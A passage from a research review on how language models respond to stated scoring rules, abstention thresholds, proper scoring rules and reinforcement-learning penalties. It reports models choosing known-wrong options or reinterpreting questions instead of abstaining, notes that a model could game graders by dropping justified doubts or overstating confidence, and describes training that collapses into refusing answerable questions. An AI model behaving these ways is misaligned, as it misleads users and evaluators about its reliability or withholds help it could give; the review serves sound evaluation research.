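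Many of the additional abstentions were sensible. GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong, up from 48%, and 19% of those that would have been right, up from 10%. Its average score rose from 0.24 to 0.34 points per question. But replying "I don't know" to everything would have earned 0.40, so a model acting on the payoffs and its own error rate would have abstained much more. A prompt can therefore improve a model's choices without getting it to apply the scoring rule.

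### Questions with no right option

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 maths problems, so abstaining was always the best reply. Models could choose one of the remaining options or reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt offered 4 points for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of 0.5, 1 or 2 points for an error. To rule out ignorance, the researchers focused on problems that a model had solved in all three attempts when the correct option was present.

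The table shows how often models chose a wrong option on those problems. In the columns marked "with sentence", the prompt also included a sentence instructing models to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The last column gives the results without that sentence, at a penalty of 1.

| Model | Penalty 0.5, with sentence | Penalty 2, with sentence | Penalty 1, with sentence | Penalty 1, scoring rule only |
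|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 13.2% | 12.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8% | 46.4% | 45.5% | 75.7% |

Quadrupling the penalty changed almost nothing, while the added sentence removed between a third and 70% of the errors. A vaguer instruction to abstain when unsure slightly helped GPT-5-mini, but GPT-4.1-mini chose wrong options more often with it than with the scoring rule alone (48% versus 41%).

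The flat response to the penalty is weaker evidence here than in the other experiments. A correct answer earned 4 points, so the thresholds ranged only from 11% to 33%. And a model that has solved the problem and sees that its answer is missing should abstain at every threshold, so perfect compliance would also produce a flat line, at zero.

When a model sees only the scoring rule, choosing a wrong option could be a reasonable bet. The offer of 4 points for a correct answer suggests that one is listed, and if a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model that suspects an error in its own working needs only a 20% chance of being right to break even. The added sentence makes it much harder to defend the assumption that a correct answer is listed. In one case, GPT-5-mini had read the sentence, correctly calculated that a series adds up to about 1.582, and then chose 1.618 as the "closest choice". In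 another, it noted that the right answer, 3, wasn't listed, and decided that the question must have meant a related problem whose answer is 6.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model won't apply a threshold, a program can do it instead. Moon first told each checkpoint never to abstain and recorded its answer. In a new conversation, Moon asked the checkpoint whether that answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true". These probabilities were too high, and using them directly at t = 0.75 produced a lower score than never answering. Moon therefore used questions with known answers to convert them into realistic probabilities. The program released an answer only if its converted probability was above the threshold.

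With this method, raising the threshold can't increase coverage, because any answer that meets a higher threshold also meets a lower one. The table compares this method's results with those of the "I abstain" prompt, averaged over the 12 checkpoints.

| Threshold | Answered with the prompt | Of those, right | Answered with the program | Of those, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
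| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At t = 0.5, on the scale that rewards abstention, the program scored 0.092 points per question more than never answering would have, and the prompt scored 0.025 more. Answering only when the answer was right would have gained 0.237. At t = 0.75, the difference between the program and the prompt was too small to be sure of. When Moon made the program answer as many questions as the prompted models did, it was not clearly better at choosing which ones to answer. Its advantage at t = 0.5 seems to come from answering more questions, many of which the prompted models had declined for no good reason.

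These results also somewhat overstate how well the program works, because Moon had learned the conversion from other questions in the same test. When Moon learned it from TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and scored worse than never answering. Roughly half the answers it released must have been wrong. With the datasets swapped, the program withheld too many answers, though it still beat the prompt at t = 0.5. The conversion only sets how confident a model must sound before the program releases its answer, and the level that suited one set of questions was badly wrong for the other.

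*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports the same problem with a more elaborate method. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers, using 8,000 examples from TriviaQA. On new TriviaQA questions, this raised the share answered from 20% to 31%, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and lowered the error rate among answered questions from 23% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another factual question set, the trained judge still did better than the untrained one but scored below a system that never answered.

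## Hedging, stated confidence and answer format

A test-taker who is 60% sure of the capital of Burkina Faso can write "Ouagadougou", "probably Ouagadougou" or "Ouagadougou, 60%". A right-or-wrong grader that checks only the city's name gives all three the same mark. The extra words may help a reader, but they can lose a point if a grader mistakes them for a refusal to answer.

### Making an honest probability pay

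Examiners can make the "60%" matter by scoring it. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) calls a scoring rule for probabilities strictly proper if stating exactly what one believes is the only way to get the highest expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. Prophet Arena, the forecasting benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), uses the Brier score to compare models.

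If the test-taker states a confidence of c, the expected penalty is 0.6(1 − c)² + 0.4c², which is 0.24 for an honest 60%. The table compares other statements the same person could make. Its last column uses the unsquared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

| Stated confidence | Expected accuracy | Expected Brier penalty | Expected absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
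| 60% (honest) | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Accuracy is the same in every row, so it gives the test-taker no reason to be honest or dishonest about confidence. The Brier penalty is lowest for the honest statement, whatever the test-taker's belief p, because the expected penalty for stating confidence c is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The first term depends only on what the test-taker knows, and the second is zero only when c = p. The absolute penalty isn't proper, because anyone who is more than 50% sure minimizes the expected penalty by claiming to be certain.

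Proper scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), someone who gives 99% to a false claim receives a Brier penalty of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives 4.6 for the same mistake, and its penalty has no upper limit.

Moon points out that proper scoring rules are mixtures of the threshold rules discussed in earlier sections. Suppose a test-taker states a confidence c and the examiner then picks a threshold at random between 0 and 1. If c is above the threshold, the answer counts, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Otherwise the test-taker gets the credit for a blank, which equals the threshold. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)²/2 and a wrong one earns 1/2 − c²/2. Apart from a fixed bonus for being right, that is half the Brier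 penalty with its sign reversed. Stating an honest probability therefore amounts to deciding correctly in advance, for every threshold, whether to answer or leave a blank.

### Stated confidence when errors cost more

Models' stated confidence hardly changed in RiskEval, the experiment from *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* with penalties of up to 100. For each of the ten models, average confidence on HLE at penalties of 10 or more was within two percentage points of its average over all penalties. GPT-5-mini had the largest difference, averaging 67.0% at penalties of 10 or more and 68.7% over all penalties.

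An appendix rightly calls this result "a desirable property", although the abstract presents it as a shortcoming because the models were not "cost-aware" when stating their confidence. A penalty changes the consequences of a mistake but has no bearing on whether a given answer is correct. A weather forecaster who expects a 70% chance of rain should say so to both a farmer and a wedding planner, even if only one of them should change plans.

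The penalty for a wrong answer should affect only whether a model answers. A model that is 67% sure should state 67% whatever the penalty L, but it should answer when L = 1 and abstain when L = 10. RiskEval's models kept their stated confidence steady, as they should have, but they also kept answering as the penalty rose.

Stated confidence can be steady and still inaccurate. On HLE at the higher penalties, all ten models had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for stating 50% every time. Eight of the ten did better than 0.25 on GPQA. The experiment is also a weak test of honesty, because the prompt attached no points to the confidence figure, so exaggerating it would not have earned a model more points.

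Other changes to a prompt can affect stated confidence. Zong and colleagues compared their full I-CALM prompt with a simpler baseline that ranked answers by stated confidence. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini's Brier score over all questions improved from 0.218 to 0.186. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payoffs, since the prompt's general principles may have made the model more careful about its estimates.

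### Telling models how their probabilities will be scored

A model has a reason to misstate its confidence only if the scoring rule applies to the confidence itself. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They described patients to four models and asked for the probability of a diagnosis, such as structural heart disease or diabetes. In one version of the prompt, they told the model it would be scored by squared error, and in another, by absolute error. Another version didn't mention scoring and told the model to use Bayesian reasoning, which means starting from how common a condition is and adjusting for the evidence.

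The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over four medical tasks. The first column shows how much a model's estimates varied when the researchers repeated the standard prompt. The other columns show how far estimates moved from the standard ones, as a root-mean-square average, which gives large shifts extra weight.

| Model | Variation on repeating the prompt | Shift with squared error | Shift with absolute error | Shift with Bayesian instruction |
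|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9 | 7 | 6 | 14 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 22 | 22 | 27 |

A model trying to maximize its score would report its honest estimates under squared error, which is a proper scoring rule, but move every estimate to 0% or 100% under absolute error. If its honest estimates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, moving each to the nearer end would produce a shift of about 29 points. The researchers chose the heart disease cases to cover the range of true probabilities roughly evenly, but on those cases the absolute-error prompt shifted the estimates of both versions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 by only 4 to 8 points.

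Llama 4 Scout moved by 24 points on those cases. It was probably reacting to the extra text at the start of the prompt rather than exaggerating in response to the rule, since it moved just as far under squared error, where it had no reason to move. Similarly, the models in Moon's experiments reacted more to the wording of the rule than to its threshold.

Yamin and colleagues reasonably treat small shifts as a sign of consistency, since a model reporting a real belief should report the same one under any scoring rule. The results don't show that the models noticed they could gain by exaggerating and chose not to, because both scoring prompts ended by asking for the model's "best probability estimate", and a model could simply have followed that instruction. The researchers also report the size of the shifts but not their direction, and a later version of the paper leaves out the absolute-error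 results.

Training a model on a scoring rule has clearer effects than mentioning the rule to it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether a ceasefire would be signed by a certain date. They rewarded each copy using a different one of five proper scoring rules. Honest probabilities earn the best expected score under all five, so a perfect learner would learn to give the same forecasts under any of them.

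After training, the copies differed in calibration and reply length. On 965 new questions, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 11.0 percentage points before training, 4.3 after training on the logarithmic score and 9.5 after training on a rule that emphasises probabilities near 50%. Replies averaged 363 tokens (words or parts of words) under one rule and 2,692 under another, though none of the rewards depended on length. Turtel and colleagues trained most of the copies only once, so chance may account for some of these differences. Still, the experiment shows that a model's style can change under a scoring rule that doesn't measure style.

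### Rubrics, length and completeness

No published experiment seems to vary what models are told about how a grader will treat hedging words, length or layout, and measure how their answers change. Researchers could easily run one by asking models the same questions under two rubrics, one that rewards completeness and one that deducts points for unnecessary material, and comparing the lengths of the answers. Existing studies each cover part of this.

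Longer answers may score higher because a rubric for an open-ended question is often a list of points that a good answer should contain, and a longer answer has more chances to include them. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested this by asking two models for concise, ordinary or detailed replies to 406 clinical scenarios. The median reply grew from about 500 characters to 1,900 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 820 to 2,520 for Qwen3.8-Max. Both models' scores rose with length.

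A model trying to please such a grader would have reason to write more. But the researchers asked for the longer replies, so the models weren't responding to the rubric. The longer replies may also have deserved their higher scores, because asking for detail changes the content as well as the length.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no evidence that model graders prefer longer answers when they work from a rubric. The answer being graded explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while the choice of grader explained 0.2%. Removing the rubric's criteria made no measurable difference as long as the graders kept the official answer. The study used 24 examination questions with official answers, where extra material is less likely to earn marks than on a long list of clinical criteria.

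*Rubricon* (2026), a method for writing and improving rubrics, gives a model the question and the full rubric, with instructions to satisfy every criterion, write naturally, and avoid producing a checklist or mentioning the rubric. It then uses a second prompt to identify anything a careful expert would have included but the reply left out. The purpose is to find gaps in the rubric, but comparing these replies with ones written without the rubric would also test whether the model adapts its answers.

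*RubRIX* (2026) compares replies before and after six models revised their advice to caregivers using a rubric of possible risks. Replies became 9% longer in the first revision, while sentences were about 2% shorter by the second. A readability index that estimates the school grade needed to understand a text fell by 27%. These were side effects, since the rubric was meant to reduce risk. Some of them may have come from the act of revising rather than the rubric, because a second draft is often clearer than a first.

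### How graders treat a hedge

RiskEval removes hedges from an answer before grading it. One model extracts the final answer and the stated confidence from the reply, using a fixed table to convert words such as "probably" into numbers. A second model receives only the extracted answer and compares it with the correct one. If the correct answer is Ouagadougou, "Probably Ouagadougou" gets full credit, and "probably" affects only the confidence figure.

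Graders that read the whole reply can penalise hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added expressions of certainty or doubt to answers without changing their correctness. Most of the model graders it tested were biased against these expressions, especially expressions of doubt. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models scored answers to job interview questions. Hedged answers averaged 2.61 and confident ones 3.28, and every model preferred the confident versions. Instructions meant to reduce the bias did so for some models but increased it for others.

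The interview result is weaker evidence of a grading error than the 2024 result, because an employer might have a legitimate reason to prefer a confident candidate. Both studies are old enough that current models may grade differently. If the bias persists, a model that detected this kind of grader could raise its score by leaving out justified doubts.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a hedge. The grading prompts in *Jagged Judges* (2026) define hedging to include opposing arguments and caveats as well as statements of uncertainty. By that definition, a reply that states its conclusion with certainty but fairly presents the other side is hedged. The prompts come in two versions, one with a yes-or-no verdict and one with a scale from 1 (no hedging) to 5 (extreme hedging), so a mild caveat can change the score without changing the verdict.

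### Abstentions that models don't announce

Partial hedges are a particular problem for experiments that count abstentions. A model asked who directed a film might describe the plot and mention that several directors worked in the genre, without naming the director or saying "I don't know".

Moon's main grader was a language model that judged the content of the whole reply and counted this kind of evasion as an abstention. Under the original scoring rule, without the "I abstain" line, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence, and another 7.7% abstained without declaring it there. Nearly all abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were of the second kind.

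Moon also graded the replies with a simple program that looked for accepted answers and counted an abstention only if the first sentence contained a suitable phrase. It found almost no abstentions in those three families. In a separate test of a model trained by reinforcement learning, the two methods counted 20% and 1% of replies as abstentions.

Some of the conclusions changed with the grading method. One of Moon's tests asked whether models answer more often when their stated confidence is above the threshold than when it is below. With the language model as grader, they answered 6 percentage points more often on average. With the program as grader, they answered 3 points less often, and this difference came from the OLMo 3 checkpoints.

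In another test, Moon compared the models' choices about when to abstain with a simple signal, the probability a model gives, before answering, that it knows the answer. The test measured how many right answers each would withhold for the same number of abstentions. Only four checkpoints had enough abstentions by the program's count to be compared. On those four, the models' choices were about as good as the signal when a language model did the grading. When the program did the grading, the models withheld about 17 more right answers per 100 abstentions than the signal would have. A reader who saw only the program's result would conclude that models ignore useful knowledge about themselves.

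On 240 randomly chosen replies, the language model agreed with Moon's own labels 97% of the time, compared with 84% for the program. The program also differed on which answers were correct, so the coding of abstentions doesn't explain every disagreement. Moon's finding that a higher threshold doesn't increase abstention held under both methods.

### Scores that credit uncertainty

One way to reward a model for expressing doubt accurately is to score its answer and its stated confidence together. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives a model one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty for its confidence. If the stated confidence matches the answer's chance p of being right, the expected score is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore scores 0.36 on average, and one with a 10% chance scores 0.01. More reliable answers always have a higher expected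 score, and even a poor guess loses no points on average if the model's stated confidence is accordingly low.

If the logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty, stating honest confidence still maximizes the expected reward for a given answer, but that reward no longer rises steadily with p, the probability that the answer is right. With natural logarithms, an honest model expects about −0.19 points for an answer that is 50% likely to be right. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, so a rule that is proper for probabilities can still encourage bad answers.

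Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, scores doubt without asking the model to express it. Burns's Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) uses the probabilities that a model assigns internally to each option, including an added "I don't know". In its basic form, it is

DCS = (probability of the right answer − total probability of wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know").

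Burns compares two models that both assign 40% probability to the right answer. The first assigns 59% to wrong answers and 1% to "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19. The second assigns 21% to wrong answers and 39% to "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12. Both models get the same accuracy, since both would choose the right option.

Burns applied the score to six small models on 12 benchmarks. On half the benchmarks, every model's average was negative. The best result was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 68%. On COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, Llama 3.2 3B had an accuracy of exactly zero but a slightly positive DCS. Burns suggests that the model failed to understand the format. It may also have put "I don't know" first on most questions, because favouring wrong answers throughout would have made its DCS negative.

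The score is deliberately not proper. Burns argues that a factual question has one true answer, so it is "meaningless" to want a model to report how often each option is correct. This argument is unconvincing because the uncertainty is in the model's knowledge. A test-taker can be 60% sure that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso, even though the answer isn't a matter of chance, and the Brier score rewards reporting that 60%.

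Because DCS is not a proper scoring rule, a model can score higher by overstating its confidence. Suppose a model believes that option A has a 60% chance of being right and option B 40%. Reporting those figures gives an expected DCS of 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, while claiming to be certain of A gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If no option is more than 50% likely, the model does best by putting everything on "I don't know". So DCS gives partial credit to an unsure model that doesn't know the rule, but a model that adapted to the rule would never hedge. Burns suggests testing whether models behave differently when told how the score weights right and wrong answers.

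## Whether training and ranking teach models to guess

When nobody stated a scoring rule, most models in the earlier experiments answered almost every question, as if only right answers counted. Kalai and colleagues think the way developers test models makes this likely. They prove that a guess never scores lower than a blank under accuracy scoring, and they document that the best-known benchmarks use it. They also suggest that developers choose between models partly by their benchmark scores, so the models released to the public are the ones that guess, and these models keep guessing when nobody is testing them. These claims about selection and later behavior are plausible, but they are conjecture.

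### From accuracy scores to guessing

Suppose a question has n possible answers, at least one of which is right, and a right answer scores one point while a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero. The probabilities a test-taker assigns to the answers being right must add up to at least 1, so the most likely answer has at least a 1/n chance of earning the point. Guessing it therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof doesn't show that any model is trying to maximize its score.

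Models would guess even if nobody tested them. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only to predict the next word will make up facts even if its training text contains no errors, provided its probabilities are roughly calibrated. They use the model as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid, and show that the model's error rate when generating text must be at least about twice the classifier's. No classifier can tell a real birthday from an invented one if the real one never appeared in training. By their estimate, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Guessing can therefore begin in next-word training, and accuracy scoring is needed only to explain why later training hasn't removed it.

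Kalai and colleagues surveyed the benchmarks used by four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. The other two rank models on HLE and on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software. The four leaderboards use ten benchmarks in total, and nine of these give essentially no credit for "I don't know".

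The exception is WildBench, in which a model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. But its grading instructions give a reply that doesn't help the user a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors a 5 or 6, so a reply with mistakes can outscore one that admits to not knowing. HLE also publishes a separate calibration figure, but a model could score perfectly on it by giving only wrong answers and stating 0% confidence in each.

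The survey covers headline scores, which are only part of what developers measure. HELM's full collection includes a bias test on which "I don't know" is often the right answer, and Anthropic has reported a "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6 that deducts a point for each error.

There is less evidence that developers select models by these scores. Kalai and colleagues state that developers effectively optimise them when choosing data, architectures and algorithms, and point out that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the same benchmarks. Publishing these results shows that developers care about the scores, but not how much the scores affect what they release. Accuracy scores do give developers an incentive to favour models that guess. The consistency check described earlier makes a model abstain when two of its answers disagree. On plain SimpleQA questions, it reduced GPT-5's errors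 but also lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave it out.

OpenAI's own models show that accuracy rankings can reward guessing, but also that a lower rank doesn't always prevent a release. On plain SimpleQA questions, GPT-5-mini ranks below o4-mini for accuracy despite making far fewer errors. The earlier comparison showed that GPT-5-mini was more accurate when both models had to guess, so its caution explains its lower rank. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, the newer of the two, so other benchmarks or considerations must have counted for more than this score.

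With no scoring rule in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5-mini each declined a large share of the SimpleQA questions. Kalai and colleagues' conclusion that models are "always in exam mode" is therefore too strong even for the models they tested.

### Training on right answers alone

Accuracy scoring can also affect a model directly when it is used as the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers often give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which is number-right scoring applied thousands of times during training. Researchers can test the effect by training copies of a model on different rewards.

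*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports such a comparison for three open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained some copies with a point for each right answer and nothing otherwise, and others with a rule that also penalised errors, with a threshold stated in the prompt. They then scored every copy at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where never answering earns zero. The copies trained without the penalty averaged between −0.13 and −0.50, depending on the model and the questions, while the others averaged between −0.04 and +0.03. These averages don't separate extra guessing from poorer knowledge, but the consistent gap fits the theory well.

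A reward for accuracy can also override an instruction. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on puzzles in which it had to work out which people on an island always tell the truth and which always lie. The prompt required it to reply "I don't know" if it wasn't confident. After training with no penalty for errors, it almost never gave that reply, and it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong.

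This doesn't prove that the reward created the habit, because the model rarely abstained at the start either. Mohamadi and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning abstained less appropriately than the models they came from, which comes closer to showing that training teaches guessing.

### One penalty for each model

If models guess because they are rewarded for accuracy, penalizing errors should make them stop. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this with a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each of five penalties, using 3,994 of the harder problems from the competition mathematics dataset MATH, and then tested each copy on 2,538 other problems.

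| Penalty L in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Compared with the copy trained without a penalty for errors, the copy trained with a one-point penalty (L = 1) avoided about six errors for every right answer it lost. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 points led to more than seven lost right answers for each additional error avoided. That is still worthwhile when each error is penalized 10 points.

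The improvement is slightly smaller than it looks, because the researchers counted badly formatted replies as wrong. These made up 1.6% of replies without a penalty and almost none at L = 10. The researchers also used the 2,538 problems to choose which saved version of each copy to report, which probably inflates the results for all five.

Mohamadi and colleagues re-scored the copies' answers under five scoring rules, each with a different penalty L. On three of the rules, the best copy was the one trained on that rule. On the other two, a copy trained at a nearby penalty scored slightly higher. The copy trained without a penalty averaged 0.89 points at L = 0 but −0.20 at L = 10, while the copy trained at L = 10 averaged 0.64 at L = 0 and 0.39 at L = 10.

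The prompt for the logic puzzles never mentioned points. Models trained with penalties of 1 to 5 still cut their errors to less than 2%, abstaining on most of the hard puzzles and few of the easy ones. They didn't have to work out the scoring rule to adapt to it, because training had made some kinds of reply more likely than others.

The models' written reasoning fits this. On one hard puzzle, the model trained without a penalty wrote that it was stuck but answered anyway, and it was wrong in 48% of attempts. The copy trained at L = 1 also wrote about giving up, but it then abstained in 70% of attempts and was wrong in only 8%. The researchers sorted the reasons given in 44 abstentions into four groups, none of which was about points. In 59% of cases the model cited time or effort, as in "This is taking too long".

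### Why a penalty of 20 stopped the model answering

At L = 20, the model trained on the logic puzzles stopped answering altogether. This scored poorly, although it looks like caution because the threshold at that penalty is 95%. "I don't know" earns nothing, while the copy trained at L = 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle under the stricter rule. The L = 20 model could therefore have learned to score higher by answering.

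Mohamadi and colleagues report this collapse without explaining it in detail. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show how it can happen. Suppose a model answers a question with probability a, and its answer has probability q of being right. In their analysis, the push that training gives towards answering is proportional to

a(1 − a) × [(1 + L)q − L].

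The part in square brackets is the expected score for answering, so training on each question pushes the model in the right direction. But a model doesn't have a separate setting for every question, so what it learns from one affects how it answers others.

Suppose L = 20, and the model has a 99% chance of being right on half the questions and a 60% chance on the rest. The expected score for answering is 0.79 on the first half and −7.4 on the second. The pressure to abstain on the hard questions is more than nine times as strong as the pressure to answer the easy ones, so the model may at first abstain more on both.

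The factor a(1 − a) then makes recovery difficult. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. If the model rarely answers, training includes few cases where answering earns a higher score. Meanwhile, its average score rises from well below zero towards zero, which would look like progress to a developer watching the training curve.

Many developers add a term to the reward that holds a model close to its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that the usual version of this term fades by the same factor as the reward, so it is weakest when it is most needed to prevent the collapse. The logic-puzzle runs didn't include such a term, so only the part of the explanation about the reward applies to them.

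Che and colleagues also produced the collapse on purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions and tracked 500 that it could answer. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering these questions fell from almost 1 to less than 0.01, and the probability stayed low for thousands of steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had lost little of its ability to answer them. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions in a comparison run, the model kept answering the easy ones. All three pairs of runs gave this result. A larger model with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as quickly but began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

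Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the logic-puzzle run at L = 10. The model's abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell back to about 10% by step 300. The run at L = 20 started out worse. At first, 90% of the model's replies to hard puzzles and a quarter of those to easy ones ran past the length limit, and the model lost 10 points for each.

This explanation of the L = 20 result is an inference, since Che and colleagues made their model choose between answering and refusing with its first word, while the puzzle model reasoned first. But the collapse starts when answering everything loses points, and that condition is common. By their count, at least 33 of about 36 frontier models on one public benchmark had negative scores with a penalty of just 1.

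### A habit or a response to the rule

A model trained with a single penalty for wrong answers may have learned only a fixed confidence threshold for answering, which works as long as the grading stays the same. A model that responds to the scoring rule would change its threshold when the stated penalty changes. The two would behave the same on a test that uses the training penalty. Re-scoring old answers under a new penalty doesn't distinguish them either, because the model never saw the new penalty when it answered.

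Researchers can try to train one model to respond to the rule by varying the penalty during training and stating it each time. Mohamadi and colleagues did this on MATH, picking a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random for each problem. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points from lowest to highest, compared with 34 across the five separate copies. It also did slightly worse than a model trained throughout at L = 3.6.

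That figure is the average of the five penalties. A model that ignores the number in the prompt gets the same average reward for each choice under varying penalties as it would under a constant penalty of 3.6. Ignoring the number is therefore an easy solution that isn't terrible, and the model seems to have learned something close to it.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another attempt, which failed completely. Each training prompt stated a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the penalties were set to match. After training, neither the model's refusals nor its errors depended on the threshold.

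He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to a routine scaling step. As in the training of DeepSeek-R1, many programs subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score. They then divide the result by the group's standard deviation to put all questions on the same scale. Suppose a wrong answer loses L points, a blank scores 0, and four of eight attempts are wrong while the other four are blank. With L = 1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong answers end up at −1 and the blanks at +1. With L = 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the results are again −1 and +1, and the larger penalty has no effect.

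After the division, the size of the penalty still matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and blanks together. Such groups were rare, He and colleagues found, so they dropped the division. They also gradually shrank the rewards at high thresholds during training, because otherwise a few huge penalties could outweigh everything else. Scaling all the scores at a given threshold equally does not change the best choice.

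A single model then did respond to the threshold. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematical and factual questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its average abstention rate increased from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered increased from about 68% to 81%. When they put the division back, the model stopped responding to the threshold. This is good evidence that the earlier failure came from the training method rather than from a limit on what one model can learn.

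The model also adjusted to small changes in the threshold. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the researchers raised the threshold in steps of 0.01, up to 0.95. The model abstained more often as the threshold rose, even above 0.90, the highest value used in training.

The model responded to the stated threshold but did not always meet it. At 0.9, only 81% of its answers were right, when at least 90% should have been. The worst results came from a version of SimpleQA on which the model could answer only about 5% of the questions correctly. There, the accuracy of the answers it gave fell short of the threshold by 38 percentage points on average, so it was badly overestimating how often it was right.

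The division can't fully explain the weak response on MATH, because Mohamadi and colleagues used a training method that leaves it out. Leaving it out may be why their model responded at all. They also trained for less time, showing the model about 38,000 problems, counting repeats, compared with 150,000 for He and colleagues.

### Thresholds that were not in the training

A model could also memorise what to do at each threshold it has seen. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tests this on Qwen3-14B. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning at thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. In a control version, the prompts stated the same changing thresholds but the reward always used 0.75, so the stated threshold did not affect the score.

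Training made both versions more cautious. At the two new thresholds, the original model had answered 79% of TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. The version whose reward followed the threshold answered 28% and got 22% of those wrong, while the control answered 46% and got 31% wrong. But raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 had little effect on how often either version answered. The first answered 2.0 percentage points fewer questions, and the control 2.2 points fewer.

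The model whose reward depended on the threshold was therefore no more sensitive to it than the model whose reward didn't. Its average score was 0.036 points higher, but it scored lower in one of the three training runs, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The separate answer-checker from the same project, described earlier, scored better than either model.

The scoring scale may partly explain this result. A right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one earns −t, so the difference is always one point, and a group of attempts with no blanks provides no information about the threshold. When He and colleagues used the same scale throughout training, their model barely distinguished between thresholds either. Training was also short, with only 504 questions.

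Moon trained the released OLMo 3 model on example replies instead of with rewards. Moon first estimated the probability that the model would answer each of 2,276 TriviaQA questions correctly. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the example replies gave an answer only if that probability was high enough. Without a rule, or with an instruction never to abstain, the replies always gave an answer.

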